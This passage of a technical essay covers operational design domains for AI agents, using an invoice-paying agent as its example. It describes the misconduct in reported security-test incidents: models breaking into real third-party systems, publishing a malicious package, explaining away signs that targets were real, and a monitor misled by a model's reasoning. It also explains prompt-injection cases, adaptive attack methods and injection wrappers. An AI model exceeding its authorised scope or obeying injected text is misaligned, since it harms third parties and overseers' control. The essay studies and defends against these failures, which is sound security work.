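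An attacker put an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, and the agent that sorted issues carried it out, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). This, combined with further weaknesses in how the project stored files and credentials, exposed the token needed to publish Cline. The compromised package was downloaded about 4,000 times before it was withdrawn. A domain for the sorting agent could have listed the correct repository, the correct type of input and a short title, and the malicious issue would have satisfied all three.

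The instruction can also arrive in something other than a document, such as a bank transfer. Blue41, a company that tested a European bank's AI assistant, found that a transfer of €0.01 could make the assistant deliver a personalised phishing message. This resembles the invoice agent's situation because the bank's payment records were genuine, but an outsider could choose some of their content. Attackers are also trying to obtain money directly. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency.

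### A false condition without an attacker

A listed attribute can also be false by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyses four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

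In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user in the fictional company would install a software package that did not yet exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

In the notation above, the permitted value for internet access was "none", and so was the recorded value, because it came from the prompt. The true value was "open". A falsified measurement would have had the same result, but nobody had falsified anything. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular.

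The comparison with EchoLeak helps in choosing a check. Testing the network before the exercise could have revealed the open connection, but checking the four conditions imagined for Copilot would not have revealed the email, because all four were true. The open connection also did not adapt to the model. In the July review, three incidents came from six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but an attacker who found a way to cause the same failure could try to repeat it in every run he could reach.

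The prompts also did not state which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. Correcting the row on internet access would have prevented the incident, but the list would still have lacked a row on which systems the model was allowed to attack.

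### Whether the agent left its domain or failed inside it

When a listed condition is false, the agent has clearly left its domain. The crafted invoice is harder to classify because the conditions in all six rows were true. A critic could therefore say that the agent stayed in its domain and failed at a job its makers said it could do.

The wording of the vehicle standards partly supports the critic. The note in ISO 21448 that equates "designed" with "specified" suggests that the domain is what the maker wrote. Under the permissive default, a domain that doesn't restrict who writes invoices includes invoices from fraudsters. On this reading, the agent has a functional insufficiency, and the phrase is its triggering condition.

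One argument that the agent did leave its domain is that the written list only describes the domain. Shakeri makes this distinction, defining the domain itself as the region in which a system is "specifically designed and engineered to operate safely". Nobody engineered the invoice agent to resist fraudsters, so by this definition the crafted invoice is outside the domain. But Shakeri's formula defines the domain as every situation that satisfies the written specification. The two definitions agree only if the specification is correct, and an attacker looks for situations where it is wrong.

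The choice affects who pays for the failure and what they do next:

| | The agent left its domain | The agent failed inside its domain |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Falls first on whoever ran it in unsuitable conditions | Falls first on the maker, who declared the conditions suitable |
| Fallback | Should have started, so the system needs a way to notice the exit | Had no reason to start, so limits on payments must apply all the time |
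| Repair | Restrict the conditions, or check them better | Improve the agent, or give it less power |
| Test record | The failure does not count against performance in the domain | The failure counts |

The row on the test record shows that if every attack counts as an exit, a maker could dismiss any embarrassing payment by saying the agent was never designed for that kind of invoice, and so keep a perfect record. The seventh row would make this easier, because a company that let a malicious invoice reach its agent would be misusing the agent, like a driver who switches the system on outside its domain, even though the company had no reliable way to recognise the invoice.

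Calling every attack a failure inside the domain, on the other hand, directs too much attention to the agent's mistakes. With the changed bank details, the agent made no mistake that a better model would have avoided. The company has to check the account another way, or restrict the conditions under which the agent may pay a new account.

Microsoft's response to EchoLeak fits both columns of the table. Microsoft repaired its own product and required no action from customers, as a maker does when its product fails in normal use. Receiving email from strangers is normal use of an email assistant. But Reddy and Gujral also report that the patches added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. Those options restrict the domain and prevent some useful answers.

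Anthropic's interpretation of its incidents changed between July and September. In July it considered them "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had received false information about the internet. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, took a similar view from outside the company. He had described an earlier breach by OpenAI's models as mainly a containment problem and thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's incidents.

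By September, Anthropic had concluded that the configuration error was the immediate cause of the incident, but that it had also exposed a second failure, in the models. Its researchers took the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such a sign in only about 1% of its actions. It had the information it needed to notice that it had left its domain, but it kept explaining that information away.

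One of Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake. It would have flagged only about 1% of the actions in that incident, because it read Mythos 5's reasoning, which described the surroundings as a simulation. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A detector for the invoice agent could fail the same way if it read the agent's explanation of why a payment was fine.

The September assessment still relies mainly on what the models said and did, but it is more convincing than the July one because the researchers also tested the models' statements with experiments. It also suggests that considering the three claims in the York guidance separately could settle much of the dispute. The open connection took the models outside their domain, so their conduct there is weak evidence about the first claim, that the system works inside its domain. Their conduct does count against the other two claims,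 that the system notices when it has left its domain and then reaches a safe state, so leaving the domain can explain how a failure began but does not excuse what the agent did afterwards.

The fallback was not always available, either. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but another misconfiguration kept the abort command from working. The model tried to abort seven more times during the run and went on to break into a third party's system. In a replay of a different incident, researchers gave an internal model a working way to give up without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

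Instructions in the text were less dependable. When reminded which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The company with the invoice agent should therefore build its fallback into the payment software, where later text cannot weaken it.

Removing the misconfiguration would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) separates these incidents from one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Access was a permitted condition in that test, so a false network setting can't explain the failure.

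For text written by an attacker, it makes sense to hold the maker to the written list of conditions. If a crafted invoice meets every listed condition, the failure should count as inside the domain and go on the agent's record. The maker can avoid that by adding a condition, but only if somebody can check or enforce it before the agent acts. "No malicious content" doesn't qualify, but a limit on which suppliers can send the agent invoices might, although it would still need a separate check for hijacked supplier mailboxes.

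## Writing a domain that says who can put content in front of the agent

Software cannot reliably check whether an invoice is malicious, but it can often check who was able to write it. An agent's domain can therefore list each channel the agent reads, who can write to it, and what the agent can do after reading from it.

### Four steps for each channel

Whoever writes the domain starts by listing every input, down to individual fields. The invoice agent reads emails and PDFs, but also company records, replies from the payment software and any notes it saved on earlier days.

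The next step is to record who can write to each channel. Job descriptions are a poor guide, because staff copy text between channels. If a buyer pastes a supplier's quotation into a purchase order, the supplier can write to that part of the order. Let *W*(*c*) be the set of people who can write to channel *c*. Whenever a person or program copies text from channel *b* into channel *c*, everyone in *W*(*b*) also belongs in *W*(*c*). The person writing the domain applies this rule repeatedly until no set grows.

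| Channel | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Email sender, subject and body | Anyone who knows the address |
| PDF, including hidden text | Anyone who knows the address |
| Purchase order: number and price | Purchasing staff |
| Purchase order: description | Purchasing staff, and suppliers whose quotations they paste in |
| Supplier record: bank account | Accounts staff, often acting on an email from the supplier |
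| Replies from the payment software | The bank, and payees if a reply includes their account name |
| Notes the agent saved earlier | Anyone whose text the agent has read |

The third step is to list the actions the agent can take after reading each channel. The safest assumption is that once the agent has read an attacker's text, the attacker can choose any action it takes later in the same session. The invoice agent can search purchase orders, make payments and pass invoices to a clerk. Each action may do more than its name suggests. For example, a bank transfer usually has a reference field that the recipient can read, so an attacker could have the agent send them $1 with another supplier's prices in that field.

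Wherever an outsider can write to a channel and a later action could do harm, the author then has three choices:

| Choice | Example | Advantage | Cost in useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the channel | Accept invoices only from registered suppliers | Strangers' text never reaches the agent | New suppliers have to register first |
| Restrict the actions | Refuse any payment without a purchase order | Works whatever the text says | Honest bills without an order wait for a clerk |
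| Require approval | A clerk confirms each new bank account | A person can catch a case that no rule foresaw | The clerk's time, and delay |

The procedure is manageable for the invoice agent because its task never changes. It is harder for a general assistant, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) show in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An agent told to comment on issue 745 in a software project needs only write access to one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent may already have read untrusted text. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) add in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that hand-written access policies quickly become inadequate as an agent's plans change, and they propose a program that learns policies from task outcomes. For a fixed task, a hand-written table is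 easier to inspect, but somebody has to revise it whenever the agent gains a channel or a tool.

### What Khlaaf's taxonomy leaves open

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, extended the operational design domain from vehicles to AI systems in general. She reasoned that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model across every possible use, just as no authority certifies a "generic" vehicle. Her domain has five categories: the application, the users and agents involved, the vector, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. The vector covers the attack surface, including training data, input data, the model and its interfaces. Assessors work through combinations of the categories and write an entry for each hazard they find.

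Khlaaf also argues that safety frameworks "can often subsume threat models". She defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. A threat can be a type of hazard, so a team can do its threat modelling inside a larger safety assessment. The invoice fraud supports her argument, because a team that starts from the company's loss will find the hazard whoever causes it.

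But her template does not record enough about that outsider. An entry for the fraudster's phrase would list finance as the application, input data as the vector and money as the asset, and it would be identical if the phrase came from an honest supplier's template. The users category includes data owners, data labellers and nine roles for a human in the loop, but nobody who only sends the system something to read. Her template also has no fields for an attacker's goal, knowledge, budget or number of attempts.

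The gap affects the risk index, which multiplies a hazard's severity by its probability, rated from "frequent" to "improbable". Khlaaf rejects hardware methods that assume random failures, and her paper doesn't cover how to estimate likelihood. A team that estimated the probability from ordinary invoices would repeat the exposure error. A safety analysis can include a threat model if it rates the threat separately, for example with the feasibility rating in TARA. Khlaaf encourages users to add categories, so "who can write to this" would fit under the vector.

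### Taking away one of three capabilities

Several design rules help with the choice between excluding, restricting and approving. The simplest is from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* by Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection". He warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally in one agent, because an attacker can use such an agent to find the data and send it out. He is suspicious of filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid this combination entirely.

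The rule is easy to apply, and the invoice agent breaks it. But the rule covers only data theft, and a fraudster who wants a $500 payment doesn't need to steal any data. Willison acknowledged this limit in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), where he welcomed a broader rule from Meta.

Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously, and needs human approval or another reliable check. The invoice agent has all three, so its makers would have to remove one:

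| Property removed | Meta's example | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | A coding agent that reads only material from known authors | Reads invoices only from registered suppliers |
| Sensitive systems and private data | A research agent in a browser with no saved logins | Cannot look up orders, so cannot do its job |
| Changing state and communicating | A travel assistant that asks before it books | Prepares payments for a clerk to release |

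The first option would not stop an invoice from a hijacked supplier mailbox. The third would be reliable if the clerk were reliable, but it would bring back much of the work the agent was meant to save.

In a note later added to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to one of the permitted pairs. He argued that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that answers strangers' posts in a company's name could publish something libellous. The rule also treats each property as all-or-nothing, so an agent that can spend $5 counts the same as one that can spend $5 million. Meta says its rule is not sufficient protection and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The rule works best as a quick way to identify agents that need a closer look.

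In 2026, several companies tried to remove the outbound channel from their products. In June, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison approved, because the mechanism does not rely on another AI model's judgement, and making outbound requests is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. OpenAI's security chief said the mode reduces functionality and is not for everyone.

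Lists of permitted destinations can also fail. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain web domains, including Anthropic's own file-upload service. Researchers at Prompt Armor showed that an attacker could supply his own account key and have the agent upload the user's files to his account. Another Claude tool could open addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following them. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links. An operational design domain should therefore record who can read what arrives at each permitted destination, as well as who can write to each channel.

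### Planning before reading

Another design lets the agent read untrusted text but stops the text from choosing its actions. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2025 as CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts, which would handle an invoice like this:

1. A planning model sees only the company's request and writes a short program: open each PDF, extract the order number and amount, look up the order, and pay if they match.
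2. A second, quarantined model reads the PDF and returns the values. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

The phrase that makes the ordinary agent skip the purchase order never reaches the planning model. The plan depends only on the company's request, *u*, and not on the text of the invoice, *y*. The invoice can influence which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot add a step, so it cannot take the agent outside its domain by changing the task.

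The fraudster can still influence the values. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample policy for payments:

**AG**(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

**AG** means "in every state on every path", and a tainted value is one that comes from an untrusted source, so the formula forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. This rule is sensible for a personal assistant, but it would block every payment by the invoice agent if that agent took these details from the PDF.

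The company can avoid this by having the payment software take the amount from the purchase order and the account from the supplier record. The invoice then supplies little more than an order number. But a cautious label system also labels a record untrusted if it was looked up using an untrusted number, so someone has to approve this lookup as an exception. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language with a command for such exceptions, which makes them visible to an auditor.

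Separation reduces the useful work agents complete. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on professional tasks that one agent delegates to four others. Using CaMeL in every agent lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Some tasks failed because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data. These results are less favourable than the "comparable task performance" that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) attributes to CaMeL.

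Those tests ran CaMeL without data policies. Garby and colleagues report that switching on the policies halves CaMeL's task success on a set of banking tasks. The invoice agent's work is closer to these banking tasks, and the agent needs the policies because its attacker wants to change a payment. The policies may therefore reduce task success most where protection matters most, though engineers should be able to write and test one plan in advance for a fixed task like paying invoices.

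The guarantee also has gaps. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL updates labels only on the steps that run, so it can miss a leak when a secret value causes the program to skip a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap, this one between agents, when they asked a system of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, whose planner treated the request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

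Sending instructions and data separately fixed the problem but lowered task success by another 3.2 points on average. A company that splits its invoice agent into a reader and a payer would need the same separation.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that altered pixels could mislead the quarantined model even when a second model checked the page.

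Christodorescu and colleagues object more generally that agents are often useful because they take instructions from what they read. An agent asked to summarise an issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarise both. A plan written in advance rules that out unless the planner foresaw it. Nothing in an invoice should change the agent's task, so the company loses little by fixing the plan in advance, but a research assistant could become much less useful.

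### Limiting what a successful attack can do

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some manipulation will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Customers will sometimes lie, so the company's software limits the refund each customer can receive. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It advises developers to look for a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

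OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is required. This measure is useful for writing domains. Controls should be as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system itself should enforce a payment threshold.

This approach does not require predicting what an attacker will write, and it also protects against honest mistakes by the agent. But a payment within the limit can still be wrong. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. Requiring an existing purchase order would stop that payment. A limit on outgoing actions also cannot undo a disclosure once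 an agent has passed on sensitive data.

Tight limits also make legitimate work harder, and OpenAI warns that this can push staff towards less governed tools. If the invoice agent held every second bill, somebody in accounts would probably start pasting invoices into a chatbot.

### What an approval is worth

Meta's rule and OpenAI's measure both depend on the independent decision being sound. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that it will be. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approved 97% of its permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

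The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a clerk spending the company's money may be more careful. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. People seem to give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to a long series of small ones.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against models using the check. Willison accepts that it is better than constant approvals, but he points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent confirmation. He would still prefer agents without access to harmful tools. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

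For the invoice agent, a clerk's approval is most valuable when it draws on information the sender did not supply. If the clerk sees only the PDF and an "approve" button, they have to judge the attacker's text. By phoning the supplier on a number from an old contract, they can discover that the supplier never changed banks.

The approval must also apply to the payment that the software then makes. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, handle this by writing out every field that determines the action in a fixed form, ρ, and computing

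*h* = HMAC(*k*, ρ),

a checksum that depends on a secret key *k* outside the agent's reach. The approval is valid only for *h*. The program that carries out the action computes *h* again and refuses if anything has changed, such as the recipient, or if someone has already used the approval. With this and their other protections, an agent running on GPT-4o mini completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.1%. The method guarantees that the approved action is the one that happens, but the clerk may still approve the wrong one.

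### The invoice agent's domain, rewritten

The company can now combine these rules. Language, file format and working hours stay in the domain, because they still describe where the agent reads honest invoices well. The other rows become:

| Listed attribute | Permitted values | Who can influence it | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders | Registered suppliers | Accounts staff; anyone who takes over a supplier's mailbox | Mail server |
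| Content used | Order number, amount and bank account from the PDF; email body discarded | The sender | Quarantined model with no tools; software that accepts only these fields |
| Purchase order | Open, unpaid, with the same amount as the invoice | Purchasing staff | Payment software |
| Payment to an account that a clerk has confirmed by phone | Up to $500, once per order | Accounts staff | Payment software |
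| Payment to any other account | Up to $500 each, and no more than five in any 24 hours; the rest wait for a clerk | The sender chooses the account | Payment software |
| Payment reference | Order number only | Purchasing staff | Payment software |

The $480 invoice from a hijacked supplier mailbox still passes the first three rows. But the bank account on it is new, so the payment counts towards the limit of five.

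Call a payment to an account that no clerk has confirmed an unapproved payment. If the software allows *N* of them a day, each worth at most *M*, and the company detects and stops the fraud within *D* days, the loss through this route is at most

*N* × *M* × *D* = 5 × $500 × 2 = $5,000.

The company's maximum daily loss of $2,500 does not depend on the attack success rate. If a fraudster sends *k* crafted invoices a day and each succeeds with probability *s*, the expected daily loss is at most $500 × min(5, *ks*). At 200 invoices a day and a 30% success rate, the company would have lost an average of $30,000 a day under the old domain, but loses at most $2,500 under the new one. A better model still reduces the loss when *ks* is below five.

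Suppose 20 honest invoices a day list a new account. The company pays five suppliers immediately, and the other 15 wait. The clerk still has to phone all 20, because the company relies on the calls about the first five to detect fraud within two days. Paying five without approval therefore saves no work and only gets those suppliers their money sooner. A company whose suppliers can wait a day should set *N* to zero.

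### What the $5,000 depends on

The payment software must count the payments itself, and the agent must have no other way to pay. The count must also cover the whole company, because three copies of the agent with separate counters could lose $15,000.

The 24 hours must be a rolling period. If the counter resets at midnight, a fraud that begins at 17:00 on Monday can use the allowances for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday before the two days end at 17:00 on Wednesday, for a total of 15 payments and $7,500.

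The attacker must not be able to change the list of confirmed accounts. If the agent could edit supplier records, or a clerk confirmed a new account by replying to the email that requested it, the attacker's account would move to the row with no daily limit. If the supplier had 40 open orders of $500 each, the company could then lose $20,000. Payments to confirmed accounts need their own bound, which is the total value of the open orders the agent may pay.

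The formula covers only money paid to unconfirmed accounts. It leaves out stolen data, the clerk's time and late payments to honest suppliers.

When the company detects an attack, it must also stop the agent. OpenAI notes that ending an agent's task may leave its access credentials valid, so the company has to revoke those too. If it restarts the agent without fixing the weakness, the fraudster can take another $5,000.

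The two-day detection time is the least certain part of the calculation. The limits of five payments and $500 are settings that an auditor can test in an afternoon, but detection depends on a clerk calling suppliers and the suppliers answering. If nobody notices the fraud for 20 working days, the loss is $50,000.

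## Testing the domain against attackers who adapt

The $5,000 limit holds only if no invoice can get the agent past the rules in its new domain. An auditor can confirm that each rule works on its own. But EchoLeak got past four safeguards by using a gap in each, so the company also needs people to attack the whole system.

### Six decisions before the first attack

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing who attacked, and how. The company should settle six points before the test and publish them with the result:

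| Decision | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | A payment that the domain forbids, such as one with no matching order or a sixth in one day to unconfirmed accounts |
| Knowledge | Has the written domain and a copy of the same agent |
| Channel | PDFs sent from the hijacked mailbox of a registered supplier |
| Attempts | A week of rehearsal on the copy, then 200 invoices to the company |
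| Defence in place | Everything the company will run, including filters, payment software and any backup model |
| Measure of success | The test bank's ledger shows the forbidden payment |

The goal excludes a $480 invoice with changed bank details. The domain already allows up to five of those a day, so the company learns nothing from seeing them succeed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) groups attackers by what they know about a model. Some can inspect its internal calculations, some see the probabilities it gives to possible words, and some see only its final output. A fraudster who buys his own copy of a commercial agent sees only the output, unless the agent uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and inspect in full.

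The table counts rehearsals and live attempts separately because the company can limit only the live ones. The company cannot see what a fraudster does with his own copy.

Testers should measure success by an attack's effect in the world. StruQ, a paper proposing one defence, tested whether an attacker could make a model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. That shows whether text can redirect the model, but a company needs to know whether an attack would move money. Testers should also include honest invoices and count how many the agent pays correctly, because an agent that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

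### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The easiest test is to run a fixed set of known attacks. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, made this practical for agents by letting researchers run the same attacks on any model and compare the results. It has working tools in four domains, legitimate tasks of about four steps each, and handwritten attacks inserted in predefined places.

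But developers can look at the same attacks while they build a defence. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks suited to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Their attacks all work as a loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, keeps the best ones and uses them to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

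- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which change of wording would help.
- Reinforcement learning trains another language model to write attacks, rewarding it when one gets closer.
- Search keeps a population of attacks and has a language model mutate the best of them.
- People do it by trial and error, in this case more than 500 participants in an online competition.

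Two of the defences show how large the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks can be. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions and ignore any commands in it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Participants in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

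One attack that beat prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request, was disguised as an access policy. The fake policy required the agent to invite an outsider to the company's chat before continuing with the user's request. Repeating the request does not help against this attack, because the agent treats the invitation as a step in carrying out that request.

The percentages can't rank the 12 defences, since each was tested on its own benchmark. They also don't predict how often a real fraudster would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources to test whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours does not offer real security.

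The budget in the test should reflect what an attack is worth across all the product's customers, because a fraudster can reuse it. Suppose an attack costs $5,000 to develop, and $5,000 is also the most he could take from the invoice company before it notices. He would gain nothing by attacking that company alone. If the same attack works on 10,000 companies that use the same agent, the development cost is 50 cents per company, and stealing even $500 from each would be profitable. The maker of the agent is better placed than any one customer to estimate the attack's total value.

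Fixed attacks are still useful for checking an update, because the team finds out within an hour if an old attack starts to work again. Quoting their success rate as the rate for attackers in general is a mistake.

### Channels and wordings

Test designers also have to choose where the attack appears and how it is worded, and two benchmarks from 2026 show how much those choices matter. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 cases in which an agent works for a professional in software, finance, healthcare, law or IT operations. After more than 40 turns of ordinary work, the agent encounters the attacker's text in one of three channels: a skill file (standing instructions for a type of task), an email from a trusted sender, or a web page. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model running in the agent framework OpenClaw.

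| Model | All | Web page | Email | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |

Attacks work better through channels the agent trusts more. The invoice domain admits only registered suppliers, which reduces the number of people who can attack, but an attacker who takes over a supplier's mailbox may have better odds than a stranger would have had. A test that sent all its attacks from unknown addresses would miss this.

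An attack's wording also affected whether it worked. Wei and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.6 three web pages that looked the same and arrived the same way. The model checked a command against other sources, but when a page stated the false value as a fact, the model used it in its work. A test set containing only commands would have missed this weakness. On an invoice, "our account number is now" sounds more natural than "change the account number", and it may be more dangerous.

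Each result is the majority outcome of three runs, which probably understates what a persistent attacker could do. An attack with a one-in-three chance of working would succeed in a majority of the runs only 26% of the time, but an attacker who tried it three times would succeed at least once 70% of the time.

Sonnet 4.6 was also somewhat less safe in other frameworks. The overall rate rose from 40.0% in OpenClaw to 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot, where email became more dangerous than skill files. With no more than 120 cases, the 8.6-point difference between OpenClaw and Nanobot could be due to chance, but it is still a good reason to test the agent in the framework the company will use.

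*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of channel. Its program identifies text fields that one tool can write and another can read, then runs the agent on benign tasks to record which of those fields it reads. The resulting list is close to the table of channels that a domain's author has to write, so a team could use such a program to look for missing rows. The benchmark has 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments with 512 tools, and an average task takes about 16 steps. Attacks worked better when the agent encountered them early in the task, and when they appeared near the end of the text it was reading.

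Mou and colleagues presented each malicious instruction to the agent in six standard ways, called wrappers. The table gives the success rates in per cent for two of the seven models.

| Wrapper | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Basic combined | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| "Important" template | 51.5 | 23.1 |
| Multi-turn | 33.4 | 24.2 |
| Decision hijacking | 44.8 | 36.3 |
| Reasoning criteria | 45.0 | 63.2 |
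| Tool selection | 59.1 | 32.6 |
| Average | 39.2 | 30.5 |
| Highest | 59.1 | 63.2 |

A team that tested GPT-5 with only the basic wrapper would have reported an attack rate of about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a lower average rate, but an attacker who can try all six wrappers will use the one that works best, and Gemini's highest rate is slightly worse. The highest rate is therefore the right one to report for a domain.

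Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to an agent deployed today. The effects of channel and wording will probably last longer, though a team should check them on its own system.

### From one attempt to many

Repeated attempts follow the same formula as fake road signs. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *s*, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. At 8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 57%. The formula also applies to systems with high robustness scores. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect prompt injection and 99.99% robust to direct attacks, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). If each indirect attempt has a 2.87% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten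 independent attempts is 25%.

Real attempts are not independent, and the error can go either way. All three cases below start with an 8% chance on the first attempt:

| What happens | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Every company has the same 8% chance of falling each time | 57% |
| Eight companies in a hundred always fall, and the rest never do | 8% |
| The attacker learns, and the rate rises by two points after each failure | 85% |

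Developers' own figures show that some targets are much weaker than others. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would pass 99% after 24 tries. The actual figure after 200 tries was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages fit 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so all 200 attempts seem to have failed in a few scenarios.

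A later test shows the same clustering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety test report the company published with the model on 1 September, also covers older models, including Claude Opus 5. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. It succeeded five times, always in the same scenario. If all 14 had been equally vulnerable, the chance of all five successes falling in one scenario would have been about one in 38,000.

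The company therefore can't tell from a single average whether its own agent is one of the weak targets. It should ask for the success rate after one attempt and after many, and for the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

A safeguard can greatly reduce an attacker's success rate per attempt while barely reducing the number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeds. Anthropic tested coding agents with and without probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. Against a strong attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The probes would therefore do little to stop someone who gets 200 attempts, though they would help greatly if the attacker had only one.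 They would be much more useful if the company also limited live attempts, for example by suspending a supplier after a few rejected invoices.

### What zero successes show

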